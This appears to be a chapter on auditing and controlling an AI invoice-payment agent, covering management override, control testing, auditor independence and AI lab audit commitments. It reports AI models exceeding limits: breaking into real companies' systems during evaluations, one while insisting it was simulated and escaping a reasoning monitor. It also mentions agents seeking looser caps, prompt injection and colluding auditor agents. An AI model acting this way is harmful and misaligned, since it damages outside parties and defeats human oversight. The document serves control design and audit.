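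The company should repeat the comparison after adding each layer, because the remaining failures change. Once the calls are in place, 2.9 bad payments remain, two of them frauds. Having a different employee call every supplier a second time would cost another $2,000. Even if the second calls caught both frauds, the saving would only equal the cost.

A narrower check may still be worthwhile. A fraudster might defeat the first call by changing the supplier's telephone number beforehand, and perhaps 20 of the 200 requests come from suppliers whose number also changed in the past year. Asking a known contact at each of those suppliers to confirm the change another way would take 15 minutes per request and cost about $200 a month. If it stopped one of the two frauds, it would save $1,000.

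That leaves 1.9 bad payments a month, worth at most $1,900. To be justified by ordinary losses alone, a further layer must cost less than this, and usually much less, because it will catch only some of the remaining bad payments. The manufacturer could reasonably stop adding layers here. It may also find that an older layer no longer pays for itself. To check, it can calculate how many more bad payments would get through without that layer, using what the other layers actually catch rather than their separate success rates.

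Monthly averages are a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the agent sends out $10 million by mistake and the company cannot recover it. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, so a payment cap that reliably prevents this for $24,000 a year is worth having, even though it will seem to do nothing in most years. If the loss would bankrupt the company, the cap is worth more than $100,000 a year.

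## Protecting the controls from being overridden

The manufacturer's layers hold bad payments to 1.9 a month only while they stay switched on. The IT department runs both the gate and the monitor, so one administrator could raise the gate's payment cap and silence the monitor. Auditors call it management override when the people in charge of a control set it aside.

Adding more ordinary controls does not protect against override. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that someone uses an administrator account to lift the limits and send $1 million to their own account. The expected loss is $20,000 a year, and a second monitor would not reduce it if the same person could switch that monitor off too.

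People may override controls without intending to steal. In *Management Override*, the Minnesota Office of the State Auditor warns public bodies about officials with strong personalities and those with "too many important things to do" to follow procedures.

### How auditors look for override

*Management override of internal controls* (2005), a paper from the American accountants' institute (AICPA), describes override in its subtitle as "the Achilles' heel of fraud prevention". The paper covers the work of audit committees, the groups of board members who oversee a company's accounts. In *Achilles' heel*, Morrow imagines an audit committee chair learning that the company may have overstated last year's revenue, although management and the auditors had both approved its controls. The managers who had designed the controls could also bypass them.

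Testing whether a control works will not reveal this, because the control may work perfectly on every transaction that goes through it. PCAOB's *AS 2401*, the fraud standard of the US regulator for auditors of listed companies, therefore requires three tests aimed at override:

- Journal entries, the individual records that make up the accounts: the auditor selects some and checks the evidence behind them. Suspicious signs include round numbers, rarely used accounts, missing explanations, and entries by people who do not normally make them.
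- Estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay: the auditor compares last year's estimates with what happened, to see whether management's errors lean in a convenient direction.
- Significant unusual transactions: the auditor asks what business purpose each one served and whether the right people approved it.

The auditor has to examine actual journal entries even if the controls over them seem effective. These tests can still fail because, as the PCAOB acknowledges, auditors rarely authenticate documents, and people who collude can give auditors consistent but false explanations.

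All three tests also apply to the invoice agent. The closest equivalents of a suspicious journal entry are a change to the gate's settings and a payment that someone entered by hand. An estimate might be an IT manager's prediction that a looser alert threshold would miss no bad payments, and an auditor can check that prediction three months later. The unusual transactions to examine are those that went through while a control was off.

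COSO uses "override" only for illegitimate acts, such as inflating profits to earn a bonus. It calls a legitimate departure from the rules "management intervention" and considers it necessary, since no process can anticipate every case. Managers usually carry out interventions openly and hide overrides. For AI agents, it is more practical to use "override" for both and to judge each one by whether someone approved and recorded it, because it may be impossible to establish an agent's motive for switching off a check.

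### Override in known frauds

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 frauds that people committed against their own employers. ACFE members investigated the cases between January 2024 and September 2025. They named a lack of controls as the main weakness in 33% of cases, override of existing controls in 19%, and a lack of management review in 18%.

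Senior people did the most damage:

| Position | Share of cases | Median loss | Median time before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months |

The power to override controls may explain part of this difference, but executives also have access to more money. Override was the main weakness in about a fifth of cases at each of the three levels, so the problem is not limited to executives. Any employee or agent with the right login can override a control.

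The median fraud lasted 12 months. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15% and management reviews 13%. More than half of the tips came from employees, so a company that replaces clerks with an agent also loses people who might have noticed and reported a fraud.

The survey covers only detected frauds, so it cannot show how common override is among undetected ones. Override could be more common there if people who can switch off controls can also hide the evidence. The survey also excludes frauds that are still running, so 12 months may understate how long frauds typically last.

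### Citigroup's mistaken trade

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, which created an order for $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), in which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined the firm, gives the amounts at each layer:

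| Layer | Stopped | Still going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks on the size of each share order | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Warnings that the trader could dismiss | Nothing | $196 billion |
| Orders that the trading system did not accept | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions once selling had begun | $163 billion | $24.6 billion |
| Cancellation by the trader after 14 minutes | The rest | $1.4 billion already sold |

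The published amounts do not add up exactly. The control layers and the trader together stopped 99.7% of the order, but the firm still sold about 24 times what the trader intended. It lost $48 million, and several European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes.

The system rejected the $7 billion of orders partly by luck, because data was missing and markets were closed for a holiday. The selling software was also spreading the sales over the day, which probably explains why it had sold so little after 14 minutes.

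The hard blocks and the warnings appeared in the same pop-up window, which listed 711 messages and showed 18 at a time. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, 65 of the messages were hard blocks. The trader dismissed the other 646, all warnings, with one click and without scrolling down, then clicked "OK" on a second window that showed a total of about $196 billion.

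One of the 646 warnings was that the whole order exceeded $100 million, but it could not display the order's value because price data was missing. The same missing data caused a field that the trader used to check the order to show 58 million, the figure the trader expected, so the mistake looked correct.

A hard block on the total value would have cancelled the entire trade. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the trade, but the firm did not introduce one in London until 11 days later.

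The trader was not trying to defeat the controls. The case shows that a dismissible warning adds little protection compared with a hard block. An agent that can dismiss warnings by repeating its request can bypass them just as the trader could.

### Control over changes to the controls

A trader could not dismiss the firm's hard blocks, but someone had to be able to change the blocks' settings. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), which covers the four years up to the trade, describes how loosely the firm managed these changes.

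In a separate system that quoted prices to clients, traders changed the maximum trade size about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval from a risk committee. The traders did not know they needed approval, and the system evidently did not block the changes. Internal auditors also reported in August 2020 that nobody in the firm's European share-trading business was monitoring how often traders dismissed warnings.

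In January 2021, staff switched off a check in the firm's order-routing software because another system already performed it. At the same time, a bug switched off three more checks, on duplicate orders, volume and price. In May the software began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second for one client's trade, and it generated more than a million before IT staff stopped it. The firm's monitoring staff had received no alert because the checks that would have raised one were off.

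To catch this kind of failure, the manufacturer should treat an unusual absence of refusals as a warning. If the gate normally refuses ten payments a day and refuses none on Tuesday, someone should check whether it is still running.

### Who can set aside the agent's controls

The manufacturer can apply the same question to each part of its system:

| What someone could change | Who has the power | Example of an override |
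|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Accounts manager and IT staff | Deleting the rule about delivery records |
| Permissions | IT administrators | Letting the agent edit supplier records again |
| The gate's rule file | IT staff who maintain the gate | Raising the cap from $10,000 to $100,000 |
| Monitor | IT staff and the monitor's supplier | Excluding one supplier from alerts |
| Logs | Administrators of the server that stores them | Deleting the record of any of these changes |
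| Orders and delivery records | Purchasing and warehouse staff | Entering a false order, which the gate then accepts |

The last row is easy to miss because it doesn't involve changing a control. The gate relies on the order database, so anyone who can raise the value of an order can also raise the payment the gate allows.

An agent with administrator rights belongs in every row. A limit in a rule file that the agent can edit is a soft constraint, however strict the rule, because it holds only while the agent leaves the file unchanged, and an agent under pressure might edit it. In simulated economies run by Ling, Han and Wang, models broke an investment cap once no permitted trade could meet their target. A model able to edit the cap might have raised it instead.

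The invoice agent does not need such rights, but it could gain them indirectly. If the IT department uses a coding agent to maintain the gate, the invoice agent might send that agent a report of a "fault" in the payment cap. It could also ask a person to loosen the cap, and the person might agree because the explanation sounds technical. When an agent asks to loosen a control, the company should investigate what the agent is trying to do.

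### Emergencies, tests and exceptions

Most overrides at the manufacturer would probably start with a good reason.

The company can keep a special account that a named person can open alone in an emergency, such as when the normal approver is asleep or the normal system is down. Opening it should immediately notify the finance director and the internal auditor, and access should expire automatically after, say, two hours. The account should also permit as little as possible. If a critical supplier must be paid tonight while the gate is down, the account should allow that single payment and leave the gate's rules unchanged.

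Stopping the agent should not require anyone's permission, but restarting it after a serious fault or loosening a limit can wait for a second person's approval.

Testers may also have good reason to lower safeguards, such as to see what the agent would do without them. But a test can reach real systems, as it did in 2026 when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The manufacturer should run such tests on a copy of its system that holds no bank credentials. Testers who change settings in the live system may forget to change them back.

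Temporary exceptions last for the same reason. One control at Citigroup suspended selling in a share once its price moved by a set percentage. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, and nobody reviewed it until after the mistaken trade more than two years later. The FCA found that the old threshold would have suspended more orders and reduced the amount sold. Citigroup returned to 5% within four days of the trade.

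### Remedies and their costs

Four remedies would make the manufacturer's controls harder to override:

| Remedy | Cost a month | Drawback | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second person approves each change that loosens a control | $200 (20 changes at 15 minutes each) | Urgent repairs may have to wait | Collusion, or approval without reading |
| Every exception expires | $50 (five renewals at 15 minutes each) | The gate holds good invoices if an exception ends too soon | Exceptions that people renew out of habit |
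| The company keeps a log that its operators cannot edit | $180 ($100 for storage and two hours of reading) | Nobody can easily remove private data logged by mistake | Actions that the system never logged |
| The internal auditor reports overrides directly to the board | $40 (one hour of preparation) | Directors have to spend time on it | Overrides that the directors themselves want |

The remedies cost a total of $470 a month, or $5,640 a year. The expected loss is $20,000 a year, so the remedies pay for themselves if they prevent a little over a quarter of it.

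The second person should see the old and new settings side by side, and the software should block the change until that person approves it. The second person should also be someone the first cannot give orders to, because managers can direct employees to take part in a fraud, as the PCAOB notes. This protection is still limited, since 49% of the ACFE's cases involved two or more people acting together.

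Requiring approval only for changes that loosen a control saves reviewers time. Of the 985 unapproved changes the PRA described, 31 raised the limit. At 15 minutes each, reviewing all 985 would have taken 246 hours, while reviewing only the 31 increases would have taken about eight.

When an exception expires, the system should automatically restore the old setting. Each renewal should require a new reason and a new approval. After two renewals, the company should either end the exception or adopt it as a permanent rule with its own entry in the risk and control matrix.

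The payment service can protect the log by immediately sending each new record to storage that allows additions but no changes, under an account that only the internal auditor controls. Each record can also contain a digest of the record before it, like the digest that ties an approval to its payment. If someone alters or deletes a record, the digest in the next record no longer matches. A person who could rewrite the whole log could recalculate every digest, so the auditor should keep a separate copy of each day's last digest.

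Reports to the board should list each override, who requested and approved it, how long it lasted, and which payments went through during that time. The reports should not go through the finance director or the head of IT, who may have requested some of the overrides. Under PCAOB's standard, evidence of fraud by senior management likewise goes directly to the audit committee. Staff also need a direct route to the board, because ACFE found that whistleblowers who did not use a formal channel most often went to their direct supervisor, who may be the person overriding the control.

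The manufacturer can also ask its bank to enforce a daily payment limit that only two company officers together can raise, so that its own administrators cannot override it. Even someone who controlled every computer in the company could not send more than that in a day. But the limit has to be high enough for busy days, so it can reduce the size of a loss but not prevent one.

### One payment limit, raised twice

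Suppose the order database fails for two days. The gate blocks all payments, as it should, and by the third morning about 1,000 invoices worth $1 million are waiting. The agent's daily ceiling is $600,000, so it will pay some suppliers late unless someone raises the ceiling.

In the version that goes well, the accounts manager asks for a $1 million ceiling until midnight, citing the outage. The internal auditor confirms that the database failed and that the backlog is about the right size, then approves the change. All the other rules stay on. At midnight the system restores the $600,000 ceiling, and the next morning an accountant checks 20 of the day's payments against their orders. The two approvals and the check take under four hours and cost about $150. The override appears in the next report to the board.

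In the version that goes badly, the accounts manager calls a friend in IT, who logs in with a shared administrator password and sets the ceiling to $10 million so nobody has to ask again. The friend also pauses the monitor, because the backlog would set off too many alerts. The suppliers are paid that day, and the two agree to restore the settings on Monday, but each assumes the other has done it.

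Three months later, a software update cuts the gate off from the payment history. The duplicate check and the limit on each order stop working because both depend on that history. The agent starts paying old invoices again and sends out $2.5 million before the accountant sees the bank statement the next morning. The old ceiling would have stopped it at $600,000. The log shows only that "admin" changed the ceiling, so the investigators cannot tell at first whether the change was made to commit fraud or as a favour.

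## Testing the controls and choosing who tests them

If nobody tests the agent's payment ceiling, the manufacturer may learn that it stands at $10 million only after the agent has sent out $2.5 million by mistake. An auditor could find the same fault in a few minutes by submitting a request that takes the day's total above $600,000 and checking whether the payment service refuses it. (The money should be addressed to another of the company's own accounts, in case the service does not.)

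### Design first, then operation

Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing internal control at companies listed in the US, auditors test a control's design first and then its operation. The company learns little from testing the operation of a badly designed control, because the gate can apply its rules perfectly and still pass all 15 frauds.

Auditors often test design with a walkthrough. They follow one transaction from its origin to the accounts, using the same documents and software as the staff, and ask people at each step what should happen. At the manufacturer, the auditor might follow an $1,800 invoice from the supplier's email to the bank statement. A second walkthrough should follow a change of bank details, because an ordinary invoice never reaches the telephone check.

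To test operation, auditors can gather four kinds of evidence, which PCAOB ranks from weakest to strongest:

1. Inquiry: the auditor asks an employee whether they telephone suppliers about new accounts.
2. Observation: the auditor watches the employee make a call.
3. Inspection: the auditor reads the approval forms and checks that each one gives the number called and the person who confirmed.
4. Re-performance: the auditor calls some of the suppliers again and compares the answers.

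Inquiry alone is never enough. An agent's statement that it checked the delivery record is inquiry too, and probably a weaker form of it.

Auditors need these tests even when they find no errors in the accounts. The PCAOB does not let them conclude from the lack of errors that a control works, because there may have been no errors for the control to catch.

The PCAOB lets auditors skip a control that duplicates another, unless redundancy is itself the aim. A layered system is redundant on purpose, so the manufacturer has to test each layer separately. If the gate stops every test payment, none reaches the monitor behind it, and the test doesn't show whether the monitor works. To test the monitor, the auditor can send the same payments to a copy of the system with the gate turned off.

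### Grading what the tests find

Auditors sort the faults they find into three grades:

| Grade | Meaning in PCAOB's standard |
|---|---|
| Deficiency | A necessary control is missing, would not meet its aim, or does not operate as designed |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough for the people who oversee financial reporting to know about |
| Material weakness | There is a reasonable possibility that a material error in the accounts will get through or be found too late |

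An error is material if it is large enough to matter to someone who relies on the accounts. A single material weakness is enough for the auditor to conclude that the company's internal control is not effective.

This scale covers only errors in financial statements, and an agent can do other kinds of harm. A leaked price list might never appear in the accounts, and a company that correctly records a fraud as a loss has accurate accounts but has still lost the money. The manufacturer can still use the scale by grading possible losses instead of accounting errors. Suppose its board decides that losing $1 million in one incident would be material.

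The grade depends on how likely a failure is and how large it could be, and the PCAOB says explicitly that it does not depend on whether an error has happened. The $10 million ceiling was therefore a material weakness during the three months when no error occurred.

A compensating control can lower the grade, but only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect a material loss. Here is how that might work at the manufacturer:

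| Finding | Compensating control | Largest plausible loss | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of 60 approval forms do not name the person who confirmed the new account | A second employee calls back a few suppliers each month | A few thousand dollars | Deficiency |
| The agent's daily ceiling is $10 million | A reviewer checks 200 payments at the end of the month | $10 million or more | Material weakness |
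| The agent's daily ceiling is $10 million | The bank refuses to send more than $700,000 a day, and an accountant checks its statement each morning | $700,000 | Significant deficiency |

The monthly review is a control, but it comes weeks too late to limit this loss. The bank's limit works only with the morning check, because without that check the agent could lose $700,000 every day. The auditor has to test both the limit and the morning check before lowering the grade.

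Several small deficiencies can add up to a material weakness. A shared administrator password, a paused monitor and an unread log might each look minor, but together they would let one person raise the spending limit and pay themselves without being noticed.

### How many tests are enough

The number of tests depends mainly on whether a fixed rule, a person or a model performs the control.

The gate's $10,000 cap always produces the same result for the same request, so a handful of tests can cover it. The auditor might try amounts just below, exactly at and just above the limit, then an amount in a foreign currency, a request with no amount, and a request made while the order database is down. If a control is fully automated, the PCAOB allows auditors to rely on the earlier test in later years, a practice it calls benchmarking. They must confirm that the control has not changed and keep testing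 how the company manages changes and access to its software.

A control can also fail when the data or settings it depends on change. When an update cut the manufacturer's gate off from the payment history, the duplicate check stopped working although nobody had edited its rules. The PCAOB gives the example of a control written for a file of positive amounts, which fails once negative amounts appear. Auditors therefore have to repeat the original test from time to time.

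People and models can get a case wrong even if they handled it correctly before. Jing found that models often gave different answers when they judged the same case several times. The auditor therefore needs a sample rather than a single test.

If a control fails in a share p of cases and the tests are independent, the chance that n tests show no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A control that fails at least 5% of the time has at most a 4.85% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of passing 59 tests in a row, so 59 clean tests support a failure rate below 5% with 95% confidence. To support a rate below 1% with the same confidence, the auditor needs 299 clean tests, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is 4.95%.

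| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Cost if each test is a $10 telephone check | Cost if each test is a $0.22 model decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 | $590 | $13 |
| 1% or more | 299 | $2,990 | $66 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | $29,950 | $659 |

As a rule of thumb, the number of clean tests is about three divided by the failure rate.

To support a failure rate below 5% with one failure allowed, the auditor needs 93 tests and should choose that number before starting. If the auditor plans 59 tests, sees one failure, and then passes the control if 34 more tests are clean, a control with a 5% failure rate has a 7.5% chance of passing overall, up from 4.9% under the original plan of 59 tests with no failures allowed.

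The auditor also needs to plant bad cases and count how many get past the control. If 1% of payments are bad, a random sample of 59 has a 55% chance of containing no bad payments, so a clean result would be almost no evidence that the control catches them.

Some useful controls will never get through a test without a miss. In the running example, the telephone check stops 12 of 15 frauds, so it misses 20%. With 59 planted requests, it would miss about 12, and the auditor could conclude that the true miss rate is probably between 12% and 32%. The PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective without working every time, so the company should decide in advance what miss rate it will tolerate. It should also spread the planted requests out over time, because adding 59 to the 200 real ones in a single month would alert the staff and make them look more careful than they usually are.

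### When a clean result stops being valid

If the model behind the control changes the day after the auditor runs the 299 tests, the results are evidence about a control that the company no longer uses.

A company may not know that the model behind a control has changed. *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a provider can replace a model without changing its name, or send requests to a different version, while the control goes on returning plausible results. A change to the instructions can matter just as much. In Gamage's experiment, adding descriptions of more tools made one model break a formatting rule more often.

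Lupo and colleagues propose software that ties every test result to the exact configuration that produced it. If the configuration changes, the software stops counting the old results and marks the control "inconclusive" until new ones arrive. The company's policy then determines whether to block the work or let it through as a recorded exception. The researchers tested the software with 80 stored runs of a bug-finding agent on two OpenAI models. After a policy change, it updated the verdict for one control in about a millisecond and for 1,000 controls in 1.62 seconds.

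These timings show that the bookkeeping can keep up with a busy company, but the experiment did not measure whether the bug-finding agent finds bugs. Someone still has to run the new tests. Testing a model approver on 299 decisions costs about $66, so the manufacturer could repeat the tests after every change and once a week in between, in case the provider has made an unannounced change.

A failure rate measured on a random sample can understate the risk from fraudsters, who do not pick invoices at random. Suppose 1% of false invoices have a particular unusual layout, and a model approver passes all of these and rejects the rest. An auditor's sample would correctly put the failure rate at about 1%, but a fraudster who discovers the layout will use it every time, and the control will fail every time. A fraudster who has not discovered it can keep trying, and if each attempt has an independent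 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success.

A random sample works well for testing a control against ordinary mistakes but poorly for testing it against attacks, so the company also needs skilled testers who study the control, change their approach after each refusal, and report how long they took to get past it.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. If the auditor makes 299 test invoices by changing the date on a single invoice, a clean result is evidence about little more than that invoice. A smaller sample with different suppliers, amounts and kinds of fraud is more informative than a large sample of near-copies.

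### A control that nobody had tested

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that a control it relied on, the isolation of its cybersecurity tests from the internet, had not existed. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into fictional companies on a network meant to be closed. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that had built the tests.

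Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, which it grouped into three incidents, a model broke into the real systems of an outside organisation:

| Model | Runs | What happened | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | It obtained login details and several hundred rows of a real company's data | No, although it recognised that the company was real |
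| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | It published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's systems | No, it maintained that it was in a simulation |
| An internal research model | 1 | It broke into one company's application | Yes, once it concluded that the target was real |

The network isolation was absent throughout the affected tests. The rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, shows only how rarely a model used the connection to attack someone. Treating it as the isolation's failure rate would mean judging a control by the absence of damage, which PCAOB warns against.

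The two companies had relied on what auditors call inquiry. Each acted on its understanding of what the other had set up, and neither re-performed the control, for example by trying to open a web page from inside the test network. The sentence in the instructions made things worse because it presented the control as a fact and gave the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise.

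Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, acknowledged that the company had largely relied on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation, to monitor runs as they happen, and to word boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment.

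The search for incidents was a detective control, and it too had a fault. In August, while collecting records for the independent evaluator METR, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that the July search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that software flagged. The second search found all four known incidents and no others as serious.

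Finding four out of four is encouraging but weak evidence. A search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The people who designed the search also knew about these four incidents. A stronger test would hide a few dozen realistic incidents in the records and count how many the search finds.

Using Claude to review Claude also risks a common-cause failure, in which the same error affects both the agent and its reviewer. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic's new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

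Anthropic also revised its view of the cause. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. After re-running parts of the incidents with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and had been reckless. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude said.

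Pre-release testing had not revealed the risk of behaviour this severe. In a later simulation of a similar exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The results therefore don't show how the newer models would act on a real network, and running the same simulation more times would not settle the question.

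### Three lines of responsibility

Someone has to check whether a control exists, and many companies divide this work according to the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors last revised in 2020. The first line is the managers who do the work and run its controls. The second is specialists in risk, compliance or security who advise and challenge those managers. The third is internal audit, which tests the work of the other two and reports to the board.

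| Line | At the manufacturer | Responsibility for the agent's controls |
|---|---|---|
| First | Accounts manager and IT department | Run the controls and repair them |
| Second | Risk manager | Sets acceptable miss rates, plants false requests and reviews exceptions |
| Third | Internal auditor | Tests whether the first two lines do this, and tells the board |

It is easy to blur the division between operating controls and testing them. During the database outage described earlier, the internal auditor approved the higher payment ceiling. That was better than no second approval, but it made the auditor part of the control, so somebody else now has to test it. The risk manager would be a better choice to approve the next exception.

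Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, has applied the model to AI developers. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) argues that it could reveal risks that no team covers and help the board oversee management. In *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett argues for the third line. A developer's board otherwise learns about risk mostly from the executives it is supposed to oversee. An audit team independent of those executives can find practices that do not work, give the board a more accurate picture, and act as a contact for whistleblowers.

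Schuett concedes that there is little empirical evidence for these benefits, that internal audit costs money and slows work down, and that its value depends on the auditors' ability and willingness to find problems.

Qualified testers are hard to find because few auditors understand how developers train and test AI models, and most people who do can earn more by building them. The Anthropic case suggests that this shortage matters less for some controls than for others. An auditor with ordinary IT skills could have checked whether the test machines were online. But working out whether Mythos 5 believed its own statements took repeated experiments and analysis of the model's internal activity. For that work, an audit team would have to rely on the researchers it is auditing or hire outside specialists.

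Willingness to report problems is harder to secure because internal auditors work for the company they audit. Their pay may depend on its success, and a researcher who joins the audit team for two years may hope to return to their former manager. Reporting to the board helps only if the board wants to hear bad news. A company can reduce the problem by giving the board the power to appoint and dismiss the head of audit, and by not letting auditors review their former team's work for at least a year.

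Under PCAOB rules, outside auditors should not use the work of a company's own staff who are low in either competence or objectivity, even if they are high in the other. This standard also works well for choosing who tests the controls on AI agents. It excludes a brilliant safety researcher who audits their own monitor, as well as an independent accountant who cannot follow what the monitor does.

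### Grading an auditor's independence

Auditors usually treat independence as something that a person either has or lacks. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* proposes a scale instead. Its protocol scores an audit from 0 to 3 on three questions:

| Score | Who controls the auditor? | What does the auditor's AI share with the agent? | Who could have altered the evidence unnoticed? |
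|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or the people who operate it | Model, instructions, tools and hosting | The agent |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Some tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or the model's provider |
| 2 | A separate firm that the company pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, by inventing a record before anyone has secured it |
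| 3 | A third party, with enforceable rights of access | No AI model at all, or none in common | Only someone who defeats the secure hardware that produced it |

The audit's overall grade is its lowest score, on the argument that someone seeking an undeserved good result needs to exploit only the weakest point. A regulator's auditor who uses the agent's own model to review the agent's own account of events gets 0.

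Three further rules support the grades. If a company will not disclose which models and tools it uses, the second score cannot exceed 1. A named person, not an AI system, must sign the opinion. Each important record must include a description of what it covers and leaves out, because a record can be incomplete even if nobody has tampered with it. For example, the records in Anthropic's first search may all have been genuine, but they did not cover every run with internet access.

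The protocol's main example is a procurement agent that matches orders, invoices and delivery records, much as the manufacturer's does. It considers four faults:

- a supplier's note contains a hidden instruction that makes the agent drop a warning;
- a duplicate invoice arrives with altered payee details;
- an employee rewrites the log afterwards;
- the agent and an auditing agent secretly cooperate to suppress a finding.

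A mathematical model then estimates how often each kind of audit would find and report a fault that the agent had missed. These are the results for whichever of the four faults each audit handles worst:

| Audit | Scores | Grade | Found and reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reports on itself | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Internal team, an auditing agent from the same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0% |
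| Outside firm using the agent's model family, tamper-evident logs | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% |
| Internal team with a different system, records from secure hardware | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% |
| Outside firm with a different system, records from secure hardware | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% |

The second row resembles a normal internal audit, with a real team and a separate agent. This audit cannot find the last two faults because anyone with access can rewrite the logs. Under the model's assumptions for the first two faults, the auditing agent catches 9.9% of what the first agent missed and the internal team reports 60% of those catches, so 5.9% of what the first agent missed is reported.

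These percentages depend on values the researchers chose rather than measured. Other plausible values give a range of 2.0% to 15.7% for the 5.9% figure, and a more cautious assumption about the best systems lowers 77.3% to 45.8%. The comparison between the third and fourth rows is more interesting than any single figure. If the assumptions are roughly right, a company gains much less from paying an outside firm to run the same model than from giving its own team a different method and better records.

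Audits with the same single grade can also differ widely. Those with a grade of 1 range from 0% to 51.6% in the same calculation. The protocol's suggested minimum for high-risk systems is 2 on every question. An audit that scores exactly 2 on each finds 45.8% in the worst case, less than the internal team in the fourth row, even though that team would fail the minimum. A company should therefore publish all three scores, although none of them measures whether the auditor asked sensible questions.

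The manufacturer's internal auditor scores 1 on the first question. A simple program that repeats the matching with data taken directly from the bank and the suppliers would score 3 on the second. The log could reach 2 on the third if an outside accountant, rather than the internal auditor, kept the daily copy of its last digest. This change would cost almost nothing, but the overall grade would stay at 1 until someone from outside the company did the audit.

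### The White House accord

The largest American AI developers have now promised something similar to this structure. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI in general. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

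1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they enter computer systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company repairs the faults it finds;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

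The first layer corresponds to the first line in the three lines model. The second layer could be either a risk function or internal audit, depending on whom the team reports to.

The accord had no dates. On 3 December the administration's AI task force agreed some with the companies, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| By | What each company has agreed to do |
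|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to have independent directors meet to check whether it is keeping to the accord |

All of this is voluntary. Mascellino reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although it acknowledges that governments may eventually turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord morally binding. The task force had taken a firmer tone in October, when it told the companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

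The commitments also give an auditor little guidance. The companies will hire their auditors a month before the companies' minimum standards for the controls are due, so the auditors may at first have nothing to audit against. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the five commitments defines a material weakness for an AI developer, states what qualifies someone as an auditor, or requires a company to publish the auditor's findings. The commitment to a board review is even weaker, since the companies only "aim" to hold one, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

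The December statement also changes the wording. In the accord, the internal team and the outside auditor check whether the controls work, but in the statement they "monitor model safety", which is itself a control. If an auditor monitored the models every day, someone else would have to audit that monitoring. The change may be loose drafting, but the companies' contracts with their auditors will have to specify which job the auditors do.

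An auditor that the developer chooses and pays would score at most 2 on the first question of the independence scale. The other two scores could be much lower if the auditor uses the developer's model to read logs that the developer controls.

Companies that buy AI models may soon receive reports from these audits. They can use PCAOB's rules on outside service providers as a guide to reading them. Under those rules, a report that only describes the provider's controls is not evidence that they work, and a report that includes tests provides weaker evidence as the tests get older. The manufacturer should ask which version of the model the auditor tested, when, and what has changed since. It also has to keep testing its own gate and telephone checks, because no audit of the model's developer will cover them.
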